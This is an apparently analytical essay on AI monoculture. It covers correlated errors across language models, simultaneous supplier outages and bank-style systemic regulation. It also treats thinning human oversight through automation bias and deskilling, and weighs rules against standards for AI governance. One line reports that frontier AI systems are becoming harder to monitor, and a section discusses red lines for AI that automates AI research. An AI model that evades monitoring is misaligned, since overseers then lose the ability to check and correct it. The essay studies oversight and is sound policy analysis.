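The term "monoculture" comes from farming, where a single disease can destroy a crop if every field has the same variety. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed that a shared algorithm can do harm even without a shock like a disease outbreak.

In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. They choose in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available. A firm can use its own recruiters' ranking or an algorithm's, which is more accurate but identical for every firm that uses it. If both use the algorithm, the firm that picks second gets the next name on the same list, with the same mistakes. Its own recruiters would have ranked the candidates independently and might have noticed someone the algorithm had undervalued.

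Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that, under two conditions on ranking errors, there is always some algorithm that is more accurate than the recruiters and that both firms would choose, but that leaves both worse off than if neither had used it. The result does not hold for every algorithm, since a perfect ranking would lead the firms to hire the two best candidates.

*Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) examines the harm to applicants whom every firm rejects. It divides the observed rate of such rejections by the rate expected if firms decided independently. If three banks each wrongly refuse 10% of applicants and their errors are independent, all three will wrongly refuse the same person 0.1% of the time. If all three wrongly refuse the same 3% of applicants, the ratio is 30. With only one bank, the ratio is always 1. The paper notes that most measures of fairness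 and robustness apply to one model at a time.

In tests on three datasets from fairness research, systems trained on the same data reliably failed the same people more often. Results were mixed for systems built on the same foundation model, a large model that developers adapt to many tasks, and depended significantly on how developers adapted it. Sharing a supplier therefore does not by itself determine how closely two systems' errors will match.

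### How often language models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, with 71 models and about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If they had picked at random among the three wrong options, they would have agreed a third of the time. Models from the same company shared more errors, but accurate models also tended to share errors even when they came from different companies.

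Some of this agreement may come from the questions, since a tempting wrong answer can mislead anyone. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that failed a legal question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time, and attributed many of these errors to tempting wrong options. Comparing models with people would help show how much of the agreement comes from the questions and how much from the models. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) allows a rough comparison: across 568 forecasting questions, the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, while the usual range among human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3.

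More recent models still share mistakes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) examines models that judge which of two answers is better, which developers use to train other models. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91–93% of the time on one test, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. By the variance formula, the three together provide about as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. Adjusting for question difficulty hardly changed the correlation among leading models on that test, which is evidence against the explanation that they err together just because some questions are hard.

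*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) measured how often every model fails at once. All 67 models, from 21 providers, got the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems wrong. That is 5.2% of the problems, compared with the 2.3% expected from the correlations between pairs of models. Seventeen problems are too few for a precise estimate, but a fault common to all the models would produce this kind of gap.

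Chen also gave models 79 science questions in two formats. For each multiple-choice question, at least one model chose the right answer, but when the models had to write their own answers, all of them got the same ten questions wrong. A regulator who relied on multiple-choice tests could therefore miss joint failures that appear in ordinary use.

The evidence is mixed. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found a correlation of only 0.12 between Claude and Gemini over 62 tasks, although eight other models had an average correlation of 0.90. Whether two systems fail together seems to depend heavily on the task and on which systems are compared.

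It is harder to show that models have converged in open-ended writing, where there is no right answer. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) asked 25 models for metaphors about time, 50 times each, and reported that the answers fell into two main groups, time as a river and time as a weaver. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, repeated the exercise with 15 newer models. Rivers appeared in 80.5% of the answers, but the answers also included many rarer images.

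They also found that answers to the same prompt look similar even when they express different ideas. Between 20% and 32% of pairs with different ideas passed the original study's similarity threshold. The original study's pairs passed it two to three times as often, so some convergence remains, but nobody had collected human answers for comparison.

These results come from tests and do not show how often deployed systems harm the same people. A bank that adds its own data and rules to a model may make errors that other banks do not. If banks buy the same finished product, the correlation between their errors may be close to 1.

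### Outages at AI suppliers

Outages show the effects of depending on one supplier most plainly. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI had simultaneous problems with ChatGPT, its coding tool Codex and the programming interfaces that other companies use to build its models into their products (McNeal, 2026, *Is ChatGPT down for you?*). Users faced failed requests and unfinished tasks.

Earlier that month, on 3 September, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok had overlapping outages. Walker (2026), in *Widespread AI outage underway*, called it unusual for all three to go down together. The companies gave these explanations, according to Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026):

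- OpenAI blamed a routing error that began at about 7:43 a.m. Pacific Time and put a fix in place 34 minutes later. It later recorded another period of errors.
- Anthropic blamed an infrastructure problem and said that the effects had ended by 9:16 a.m.
- SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, confirmed an outage at its computing centre in Memphis and apologised to its "compute partners". Some Grok services were down for about three and a half hours.

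The apology suggests that a failure at one company's data centre can disrupt other companies' services. But the companies identified no common cause, and CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* leaves open whether the overlap was a coincidence or the result of a hidden dependency. A customer who bought a backup from a second company could not have known in advance whether it was independent.

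These outages disrupted work for hours, but there is no evidence that they caused a wider crisis. Such outages would matter more if hospitals or payment systems could no longer operate without the models.

### How bank regulation moved from the bank to the system

Bank supervisors have already faced the problem of institutions that look safe individually but can fail together. Before the 2008 financial crisis, they mostly checked whether each bank held enough capital to cover its own risks. A bank could look safer by spreading its lending across many kinds of assets, but when many banks did this, they ended up holding similar assets and lost money together. Kleinberg and Raghavan cite the legal scholars Citron and Pasquale, who observed that methods of assessing credit had also converged, and failed when economic conditions changed.

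After the crisis, regulators added rules for the system as a whole. Banks whose failure would do the most damage worldwide must now hold extra capital. Under the international standard, this ranges from 1% to 3.5% of their risk-weighted assets. Regulators score banks on their size, their links to other institutions, how hard their services would be to replace, their complexity and their cross-border business. The score reflects how much damage a failure would do, not how likely the bank is to fail, so even a very safe bank may have to hold a lot of extra capital.

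A surcharge on large banks does not stop many small ones from making the same bad loans. Joint stress tests come closer to addressing that problem, because supervisors put many banks through the same hypothetical recession and add up the losses.

Financial authorities have begun to apply similar ideas to AI, though so far mainly by collecting information. The Financial Stability Board's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) includes a case study of financial firms' reliance on a few AI suppliers. The board, which coordinates national financial authorities, was concerned about how critical a supplier's service is, how concentrated the market is, and how easily customers could switch. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee had warned in April 2025 that weaknesses in widely used models could lead many firms to misjudge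 the same risks.

The board found regulators at an "early stage" in tracking these risks, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI’s Growth Leaves Financial Regulators Struggling to Catch Up* (2025). Dependence on suppliers and correlations between markets were especially hard to monitor because data were scarce. Oezcan (2025), from the board's secretariat, said in seminar slides that the growth of AI in finance was not yet transformational and that existing rules already addressed many of the vulnerabilities.

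AI experts seem more worried. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey in which 272 of them placed finance among the three sectors most vulnerable to AI risks, along with information and national security. But they were judging AI risks in general, not how likely banks' models are to fail together.

### A surcharge or a diversity rule for AI

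A surcharge on AI suppliers could be based on the variance formula. If a supplier's outage takes down all its customers, and different suppliers fail independently, each supplier adds to the variance in proportion to the square of its number of customers. A supplier with 50 customers adds 25 times as much as one with 10. A surcharge that rose with the square of market share would reflect this and give customers a reason to choose smaller suppliers.

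The comparison with banks is weaker here because a bank's capital absorbs its losses, while an AI company's capital could compensate a hospital after an outage but would not help it treat patients during one. Regulators might do better to require critical users to keep a tested backup, or enough trained staff to carry on without the system.

They could also impose a kind of aggregate cap by limiting any supplier to a quarter of the market. With four independent suppliers of equal size, the standard deviation in the example would fall from about 10 to about 5, and all 100 systems would fail together only once in 100 million days. But on about 4% of days, at least one supplier would fail, causing at least 25 systems to fail. If the country could cope with only ten failures at once, the rule would make unmanageable days about four times as common. The country would then need more than four suppliers,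 or a better backup.

A diversity rule would do less about mistakes, because models from different suppliers often make the same ones. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) asked small models for rough numerical estimates. On three of four datasets, errors correlated at about 0.9 between answers from the same model and about 0.6 between answers from different models. If failures in the 100-system example followed those figures, replacing one model with many would reduce the standard deviation only from about 9.4 to 7.7. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) also calls different vendor names weak evidence that models are independent, since vendors train on overlapping public data and often start from the same base models.

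A rule based on measured errors would be more useful than one based on company names. Hossain and colleagues found that six leading models together provided as much evidence as about 1.9 independent judges on one test, and that adding five smaller open models raised the number to 3.8. Kim and colleagues point out that leaderboards already contain the data needed to track which models fail on the same questions. New York City requires companies to audit their hiring algorithms, but researchers have done little to compare errors across firms.

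Red lines could make permitted systems more likely to fail together if only a few models passed the required safety tests and everyone had to use them. Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar objection to limits on who may build AI. Regulators could reduce this risk by measuring shared errors among the approved models before critical services depend on them.

### When a shared model is better

A shared model may be so much more reliable that the correlation is worth accepting. If it failed on 0.2% of days instead of 1%, the average number of systems down in the example would fall from 1 to 0.2. For harms that add up, such as delays to individual patients, this would cut the average harm to a fifth. The case for diversity is strongest where many failures at once do more harm than the same number spread over time.

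Diversity can also lower quality. In Chen's tests, a majority vote among three models of unequal ability usually did worse than the best of the three. On the questions about Colombian law, a vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. Combining systems helps on some tasks. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* cites an experiment in which a vote among three AI-written versions of a program reduced average failures from about 387 to 131.

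Kim and colleagues found both harms and benefits when they simulated a job market with real CVs. When 20 firms each chose a model at random and interviewed their top quarter of applicants, about 20% of applicants got no interview. If the firms' decisions had been independent, the figure would have been about 0.3%. Some of those applicants may have been rightly excluded because they did not suit the job.

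The researchers then simulated a market in which each firm filled one vacancy. When firms shared a model, applicants who found jobs were more likely to get one they wanted, because those the model rated highest had several offers to choose from. This measure leaves out people who found no job. Sharing a model also reduced the advantage of sending many applications. Someone who applied to 30 firms was about seven times as likely to find work as someone who applied to one when firms chose at random, but only about twice as likely when they shared a model.

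Firms did best with recent models from different companies, whose accuracy made up for their correlation. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) put a limit on how much total welfare one kind of hiring market could lose, and concluded that monoculture there did not seem to pose a grave risk to it. But total welfare can stay high while the same few people lose out everywhere.

A shared model is also easier to repair, because one correction reaches every user. OpenAI's fix for its routing error on 3 September restored access across several platforms without each customer having to find the fault. This advantage depends on someone noticing the problem. Error messages make an outage obvious, but finding a bias in a shared credit model would require comparing refusals across banks, and no single bank has the data to do that.

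## Whether human oversight thins out through ordinary use

Organisations that use AI usually count on a person to catch its mistakes, but that review could weaken over several years without anyone deciding to weaken it. An office might take on more cases, its staff might come to trust a system that is nearly always right, and officials who no longer decide cases themselves might get worse at judging them. Each change could be reasonable, and none would break a ban on AI acting without human approval. If human review weakened this way across many institutions, it would add to gradual disempowerment.

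### More decisions than people can check

Suppose a reviewer can check 500 decisions a day, at a little under a minute each. If an AI system produces 1,000 decisions a day, the reviewer can check half of them, and if it produces 10,000, only 5%. If the office requires the reviewer to sign all 10,000, the reviewer has less than three seconds for each.

Checking a random sample still shows roughly how often the system errs. If 1% of the 10,000 decisions are wrong, a sample of 500 will contain about five of the 100 errors. The other 95 or so go through unchecked. The office would need 20 reviewers to check every decision. It could instead accept fewer cases, or use a second AI system to pick out the doubtful ones.

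The second system may have its own weaknesses. In software security, language models now check code for vulnerabilities with the help of automated scanners. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) examines whether the models rely too much on a scanner's assurances, as people do.

### Why reviewers stop looking closely

Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. It leads to errors of commission, when people follow bad advice, and errors of omission, when they miss a problem the system did not flag.

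Some loss of scrutiny is a sensible response to good performance. Suppose a check costs $1 in staff time and prevents a $50 loss whenever it finds an error. If the system is wrong 5% of the time, each check saves $2.50 on average, so checking is worthwhile. If the error rate falls to 1%, each check saves only $0.50, less than it costs, and a manager could reasonably drop it. But without the checks, people may not notice if the system gets worse again.

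*A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026) describes a recent experiment that tested this danger with 48 physicians. An AI system helped them classify heart sounds, and the researchers cut its reliability in steps from 90% to 0%. The physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58%. The AI was always wrong by the end, so the physicians must have overruled it more often than not, but far from reliably. Only 12.5% volunteered that the system had got worse, and 37.5% said so when asked directly.

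In the last stage, physicians who had to form their own view before seeing the AI's answer were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. Earlier research cited in *Trusting the Tool* found that forming a view first reduces over-reliance, but it did not help here. Neely notes that this was a laboratory task, that 38% of the participants were still in training, and that real systems seldom fail so abruptly.

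AI help can make people worse at catching AI mistakes without much change in their average accuracy. *AI is Making People Worse at Spotting Mistakes* (Illingworth, 2026) describes a study by Stanford University and the UK AI Security Institute in which 416 people checked AI answers for factual errors, bias and unsafe actions. They were right 62.5% of the time alone, and 61.7% or 64.5% of the time with help, depending on which of two AI assistants they used. Where the AI was wrong, people caught 36.7% of the mistakes alone but 20.6% with help. The average hid this loss because help improved their judgement where the AI was right.

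People also defer when there is no single right answer. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes a trial in which 50 professional analysts did a statistical analysis with the company's coding agent. The researchers randomly chose which of two options the agent would favour, and the analysts took that option 86% of the time. If they had ignored the agent, they would have agreed with it about half the time. A reviewer checking their work for mistakes might find none, even though the agent had largely determined the choices.

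Other experiments found lower rates with a narrower measure, which counts only people who gave their own answer first and then switched to the AI's wrong one:

- *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared the US Military Academy at West Point with the general public, and found a rate of 9.0% in one sample and 3.9% in the other.
- *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found a rate of 7% among 28 pathology experts, whose results improved overall with AI. Time pressure made the resulting errors more serious but no more frequent, so a heavier caseload may add to the harm that misplaced trust does.

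Bengio and colleagues cite an experiment in which 2,784 people were less likely to correct an AI's wrong labels if doing so took extra work or if they had a favourable view of AI.

These experiments show that people over-rely on AI, but most provide little evidence about whether over-reliance increases after months of use. The physicians' experiment varied the system's reliability, not how long people had worked with it.

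### What happened to endoscopists' detection rates

The best-known evidence on skill comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied 19 endoscopists at four Polish centres that introduced an AI detection system in late 2021. Each endoscopist had already performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Once introduced, the AI was used only on some dates, so the researchers could compare examinations done without it in the three months before its introduction and the three months after.

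Before AI was introduced, the endoscopists found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations. Afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4% of 648 examinations done without AI, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). With AI, they found at least one in 25.3%. AI therefore seemed to help compared with unaided examinations in the same months, but not compared with those before it arrived. The paper suggests that randomised trials may overstate AI's benefit if the doctors in the comparison group have become worse at working without it.

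The study has several weaknesses. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which gave the centres room for more patients from the waiting list. The centres performed 795 colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second, so a heavier workload or a different mix of patients could explain part of the fall. The researchers had no data on how long doctors spent looking during each examination. Centres with the highest starting rates had the largest falls, which might have happened anyway if those rates had been unusually high by chance. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed.

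In a letter under the same title, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) offered another interpretation, which they call skill reallocation. A doctor who no longer has to scan every frame may pay more attention to exposing the whole bowel lining or deciding which growths matter. They think this becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is absent or misleading. But oversight depends on those skills. In their reply, Budzyń and colleagues said they had meant only to generate hypotheses.

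A later Norwegian trial found no loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. They measured how many examinations found a polyp of at least 5 mm:

| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
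|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Only the inexperienced group's improvement with AI was statistically significant. Some members of that group performed few examinations in the last phase, and all of them had gained experience by then, which could have hidden a loss.

The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may be temporary and disappear once AI is gone. That would be reassuring about doctors' long-term abilities, but less so about oversight, since overseers normally keep using the system. Although the two studies' estimates for experienced doctors differ, a moderate loss would be consistent with both. The Polish study estimated that the odds of finding an adenoma fell by 31%, with a confidence interval from 11% to 47%. The Norwegian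 study estimated a 7% fall on its own measure, with an interval from a 24% fall to a 12% rise.

A third study, by Okumura and colleagues, covered more than 4,700 matched cases over three years at one centre and found no decline in doctors' performance in examinations without AI. Doctors with high detection rates improved. An editorial on the study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, called the result reassuring but noted that the team included developers of the AI system. A review from October 2026, *Augmentation or erosion?*, found direct evidence of lost clinical skill only in the Polish study.

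Outside medicine, *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, 2026) reports randomised trials with 1,222 people on tasks such as mathematics and reading comprehension. AI improved their results at first, but afterwards they did significantly worse without it and gave up more often. Neither these trials nor the colonoscopy studies measured how well people spot an AI's mistakes. Someone who finds fewer adenomas alone would probably also notice fewer of those that the AI misses, but researchers would have to test that separately.

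### How an office can comply while review weakens

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, and override or stop the system. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls human oversight the safeguard that every legal regime relies on, and examines what must be true of the overseer for that oversight to be real. It cites a 2019 experiment by Green and Chen, in which people judged pretrial cases with or without an algorithm's risk score. The score did not make them more accurate, and in some conditions it widened the racial disparity in their decisions.

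Suppose a welfare office appoints a trained official to oversee an AI system that assesses claims, provides an override button, warns about automation bias in its manual and records every approval. Claims then rise from 1,000 a day to 10,000, and the official overrides fewer and fewer of the system's decisions. The office's documents look as good as before. Article 14 of the EU AI Act sets no maximum caseload and no minimum share of errors the official must catch. A court could still find the oversight ineffective, but it would need evidence of how well the official reviews claims, which the office has had no reason to collect.

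A reviewer may also lack the ability to do the job. CU Boulder Today's *Think a human reviewer can catch an AI mistake?* (2026) reports research on facial recognition, where police or other users often rely on a person to confirm a match. People vary widely in how well they can tell faces apart, and the AI systems performed about as well as the higher-scoring people. A weaker reviewer could make the result worse by overruling a correct match.

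In their position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that almost the whole burden of oversight falls on users, and that companies tell users to double-check an AI agent's work without giving them the means to do it. They ask developers and employers to build in support for critical judgement and to counteract the loss of skill.

Colorado's attorney general adopted hiring rules in November 2026 for a law that takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to Staney (2026), in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, the rules presume that an AI score materially influenced a decision if the employer reviewed it before or while deciding. An employer can rebut this presumption with evidence of what else the reviewer considered, how much time they had, and whether they had authority to disagree. Such evidence would expose a three-second review,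 but it would not show whether a reviewer with plenty of time had simply trusted the score.

### Whether AI could make review better

AI might instead let the same people review more cases and find more problems. American health records offer some support for this. *AI-assisted colonoscopy linked to higher adenoma detection* (2026) reports that doctors found adenomas in 1.8% of patients in 2015–2019 and 3.6% in 2022–2025, when AI was coming into use. Fewer patients developed cancer between examinations in the later period. The comparison used more than 3 million colonoscopy records, according to HMP Global Learning Network's *AI-Assisted Colonoscopy Linked to Higher Adenoma Detection and Lower Interval CRC*, but much besides AI may have changed between the two periods. Both rates are also far below those in the Polish study, which suggests that many adenomas went unrecorded, so better record-keeping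 could account for some of the increase.

AI may also help people learn. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025), endoscopists who had trained with AI later did better on quality measures when working independently than those who had trained without it. The study included only six endoscopists in total.

Better AI can make each decision safer even while human review weakens, but the total number of uncaught errors can still rise. Suppose a system makes 1,000 decisions a day and gets 5% wrong, and careful reviewers catch 80% of the errors. Ten errors a day get through. Later the system makes 10,000 decisions a day and gets only 1% wrong, but reviewers catch just 40% of the errors, so 60 a day get through. The rate of uncaught errors has fallen from 1% to 0.6% of decisions, but there are six times as many of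 them. Whether people are worse off depends partly on who made the other 9,000 decisions before and how often those decisions were wrong.

The weaker review would matter most if the system deteriorated. If its error rate returned to 5%, reviewers would miss 300 errors a day, compared with 100 if they still caught 80%. People could use other AI systems to watch for this, but the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that frontier systems are becoming harder to monitor.

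### Records that would settle the question

How often reviewers overrule the AI is a poor measure of how well they review, because overrides also fall when the AI improves. In the example, they fall from 4% of decisions to 0.4%, mostly for that reason. To find out whether reviewers have also become less careful, an organisation could plant known errors among the AI's decisions and record how many the reviewers catch. Bengio and colleagues mention a similar idea, "reliance drills" that test employees for over-reliance. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend tracking doctors' performance separately with and without AI, and scheduling regular practice without it.

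An office would need to keep four records over several years:

- the share of planted errors that reviewers catch
- how well the same people do the task without AI
- how many decisions each reviewer handles, and how long each takes
- how many errors an independent audit finds after review

Oversight would be thinning if reviewers caught a falling share of planted errors of similar difficulty and also did worse without AI. This would hold even if the audit found fewer errors because the AI had improved. AI would have made review better if reviewers handled more decisions, caught as large a share of planted errors as before, and let fewer errors through in total. If reviewers did worse without AI but their catch rate held steady, that would be consistent with skill reallocation.

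Offices should also start using AI at different times, chosen at random if possible. Researchers could then distinguish its effects from those of an outside event, such as the suspension of Poland's screening programme. A later period without AI would show whether lost skills return, and how quickly.

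## Whether broad standards catch what precise rules miss

A legislator could add a maximum caseload to Article 14 of the EU AI Act, say 500 decisions a day for each reviewer. The limit would stop an official from approving thousands of claims a day, but it would also forbid checking 600 simple changes of address in a day and allow 500 careless reviews of difficult cases. Alternatively, the legislator could leave the duty broad and let a court or regulator decide whether an office's oversight was good enough.

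Broad duties look promising for diffuse harms because nobody can yet describe most of these harms precisely enough to ban them. Whether these duties would work depends on who applies them and whether they cover single decisions or the combined effect of many.

### What rules and standards cost

In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) distinguishes rules from standards by when their content is decided. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before people act, while courts and officials decide what a standard requires afterwards. A rule therefore takes more work to write, because lawmakers must determine in advance which facts matter, but less work to apply than a standard, which leaves that question to be worked out in each case.

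Whether a rule or a standard is better depends partly on how often similar cases arise. Suppose a rule costs 100 to write and 1 to apply to each case, while a standard costs 10 to write and 4 to apply. Both cost 130 at 30 cases, and beyond that the rule is cheaper. At 1,000 cases, the rule costs 1,100 and the standard costs 4,010.

A country with 100,000 similar AI deployments would do well to have rules for them. But a standard takes less work than a rule for judging whether all those deployments together have left people with too little influence, because a government might ask that question only once a year and the relevant facts would change each time.

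This calculation leaves out mistakes. Bodansky's preliminary draft *Rules and Standards in International Law* (2003) gives two examples of rules that cover too much or too little. A speed limit of 55 miles per hour covers too much if it applies to an ambulance, and a ban on cars in a park covers too little if people can still ride motorcycles there. Suppose the rule in the calculation decides one case in ten wrongly, at a cost of 20 each time, and the standard makes no such mistakes. Mistakes then add 2 per case to the cost of the rule, which is cheaper than the standard only beyond 90 cases. If they added 3 per case, the rule would never be cheaper.

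Standards also adapt more easily. A duty to take reasonable care can cover new safety equipment as soon as it exists, whereas lawmakers would have to amend a rule that named the old equipment. But people find it harder to know what a standard requires, and officials have more room to favour some people over others.

Like a precise rule, a broad standard can miss a cumulative harm because it is applied to each act separately. If a bank replaces its loan officers with AI, a court will usually find that it acted reasonably, and will probably find the same for every bank that follows. Limiting the combined effect requires a duty that covers it, such as a duty on the government to keep enough people in the country who can assess a loan.

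### What changes between states

In most countries legislators write the law and independent courts apply it, but states make international law for themselves, and in most fields each judges its own compliance. Bodansky argues that a government will therefore want a rule when it worries mainly about other states' conduct, because a rule leaves those states less room for excuses. When it worries more about its own freedom of action, it will want a standard that it can interpret to suit itself.

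Precise rules matter most when each state will act only if the others do. Bodansky thinks a duty to take "reasonable" measures against greenhouse gases would achieve little, because no government would know in advance what the others would do. Arms control agreements rely on rules for the same reason. The same problem would arise for AI wherever a country with strict human review loses business to countries without it. A rival's promise of "adequate" oversight would do little to reassure a government about to accept that loss.

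Broad standards are easier for states to agree on than precise rules. In the 1992 climate convention, states agreed to prevent "dangerous" interference with the climate. They could not have agreed on a maximum concentration of greenhouse gases, and scientists did not know enough to choose one. Human influence over institutions has no agreed threshold either. States have already accepted broad wording on AI. A UN resolution described by Tech Policy Press calls on them to stop using AI systems that pose "undue risks" to human rights. Each government can decide for itself which risks are undue, even though the wording reads like a ban.

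States are more cautious about accepting a broad standard when someone else will interpret it. A government that accepts a precise rule knows what it has agreed to, but a tribunal might read a broad standard in a way that no government expected. States may therefore find a broad duty easiest to accept when nobody can enforce it. Human rights and trade law are exceptions, since both combine broad duties with independent tribunals. Bodansky suggests that this is partly because the states in these systems have more in common and trust the tribunals more. The United States and China have shown little sign of such trust over AI.

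### Nursing homes in Australia and America

In *The Politics of Legalism*, Braithwaite and Braithwaite (1995) found evidence from nursing-home inspection that officials do not apply precise rules more consistently than vague standards, contrary to what lawyers often assume.

In 1987 the Australian government introduced 31 broad standards for nursing homes, such as that staff respect residents' dignity and that the home be "homelike". American inspectors had more than 500 federal requirements to check by 1986. Reformers cut these to 357, but Congress soon added more, and with state rules included, most inspectors had over a thousand.

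Braithwaite and Braithwaite had expected the Australian standards to be unreliable. To test them, they sent an experienced nurse into each of 50 homes at the same time as the government's inspectors, and neither side could discuss its ratings with the other. The two sides' total scores had a reliability coefficient of 0.93, where 1 means perfect consistency. Even on the "homelike" standard, which had three possible ratings, the two sides agreed in 88% of homes.

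Three American studies had sent two teams to the same homes and compared the faults they cited:

| Study | Homes | Overlap between the teams |
|---|---|---|
| State and federal teams, on average a month apart | 20 | Both cited 8% of all the faults found |
| Two teams present together, in New York and Massachusetts | 13 | Both cited 58% of all the faults found |
| Two teams a day apart, in Tennessee | 21 | The second team cited 25% of the rules that the first had cited |

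These percentages ignore every requirement that both teams thought a home had met, so they can't be compared directly with the Australian figures. Suppose two inspectors check 100 requirements and each finds five faults, of which three are the same. They agree on 96 requirements but on only three of the seven faults found between them, or 43%.

In the Australian study, however, fewer than half the ratings were passes for 12 of the 31 standards, and the two sides agreed about failures as often as about passes. The result therefore can't be explained by good homes being easy to agree on. The Australian system was probably more consistent, but the studies don't show by how much.

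Some evidence from within the United States supports the same conclusion. When researchers in Wisconsin had pairs of professionals rate homes on just 11 criteria, the ratings had a reliability of 0.78. The ratings had little connection with the number of faults that government inspectors had cited in the same homes.

Braithwaite and Braithwaite watched 103 inspections in the two countries to find out why. American inspectors could not keep a thousand requirements in mind, so they forgot many and repeatedly cited a few familiar ones. Often they formed a general impression of a problem and then searched for a rule to cite. More rules therefore gave them more discretion, because they might find one, several or none depending on how hard they looked. One team found food problems too serious to check in the time available, so it passed the home on every dietary requirement and left the problems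 to a specialist who came two weeks later. Australian teams went through the evidence on each of the 31 standards together, and then had to explain their ratings to the home's managers.

This is a reason to prefer a short list of broad duties on AI to a long code, if inspectors must give reasons under every heading. But the study is less encouraging for a treaty, because it compared raters only within the same Australian state, and Braithwaite and Braithwaite suspected serious inconsistency between states. If inspectors from two Australian states read "dignity" differently, inspectors from different countries would probably disagree more about "meaningful human control".

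Australia had also worked hard to build a shared understanding of its standards. Governments, owners, unions and consumer groups negotiated them together, and 93% of directors of nursing had attended a course on them. In America, owners complained that broad standards led to unequal treatment and consumer groups complained that they were unenforceable, so lawmakers kept dividing them into narrower ones. A broad AI treaty would face the same pressure to divide its standards.

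Inspectors can also agree with one another and still be wrong. And a nursing home has one operator who is responsible for everything in it, whereas no single operator is responsible for an economy in which thousands of firms each replace a few people with AI.

### When precision moves a red line away from the risk

AI researchers see a similar difficulty in writing red lines. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025. They asked about red lines for AI that automates AI research, meaning limits that should trigger a strong response from developers or governments if a system crosses them. The researchers disagreed about whether such limits were a good idea, and even supporters saw problems putting them into practice.

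One problem was how to define the red line. One forecasting researcher said that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the risk behind it. For example, a regulator could set the limit at a certain score on a programming test. Anyone could check the score, but a system might reach it without being able to speed up research much, or speed up research a great deal while scoring below it. Leaving "self-improvement" undefined would not help either, because the term might then cover ordinary software that makes other programs run faster.

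The interviews show that some informed people take this problem seriously, but not how many. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, conducted 25 interviews, and did not report how many participants raised the point. The participants were also discussing a single capability that developers could at least try to test.

The gap between what a rule measures and the risk it is meant to limit is probably wider for diffuse harms. For example, if a treaty required a human signature on 80% of official decisions, officials could meet the target by rubber-stamping them.

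A former researcher at a leading AI company called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". Five participants clearly preferred transparency measures, such as mandatory reports on how far companies have automated their research, to fixed thresholds. Such reports would give regulators some of the facts they need to apply a broad standard, though they would not limit anything by themselves.

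### Weapons bans that depend on purpose

Because any list of forbidden substances would go out of date, the biological and chemical weapons treaties use a general purpose criterion, which bans substances according to their intended use. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, every toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose, such as industry or medicine, and holds types and quantities that fit that purpose. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has a similar test for germs and toxins.

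The chemical treaty also has lists, which determine what companies and governments must declare and what inspectors routinely check. The ban is wider than the lists. Chlorine, which is common in water treatment, is not listed, but using it to attack people is still forbidden. Investigators from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons found that the Syrian air force had dropped chlorine as well as sarin, and in 2021 the member states suspended Syria's voting rights. The general ban also covered the nerve agents known as Novichoks when attackers used one in the English city of Salisbury in 2018, although member states did not add them to the lists until the next year.

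The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectorate, and the Soviet Union secretly ran an enormous weapons programme for years after joining it. A broad ban based on purpose was not enough to stop a determined government when nobody could check compliance.

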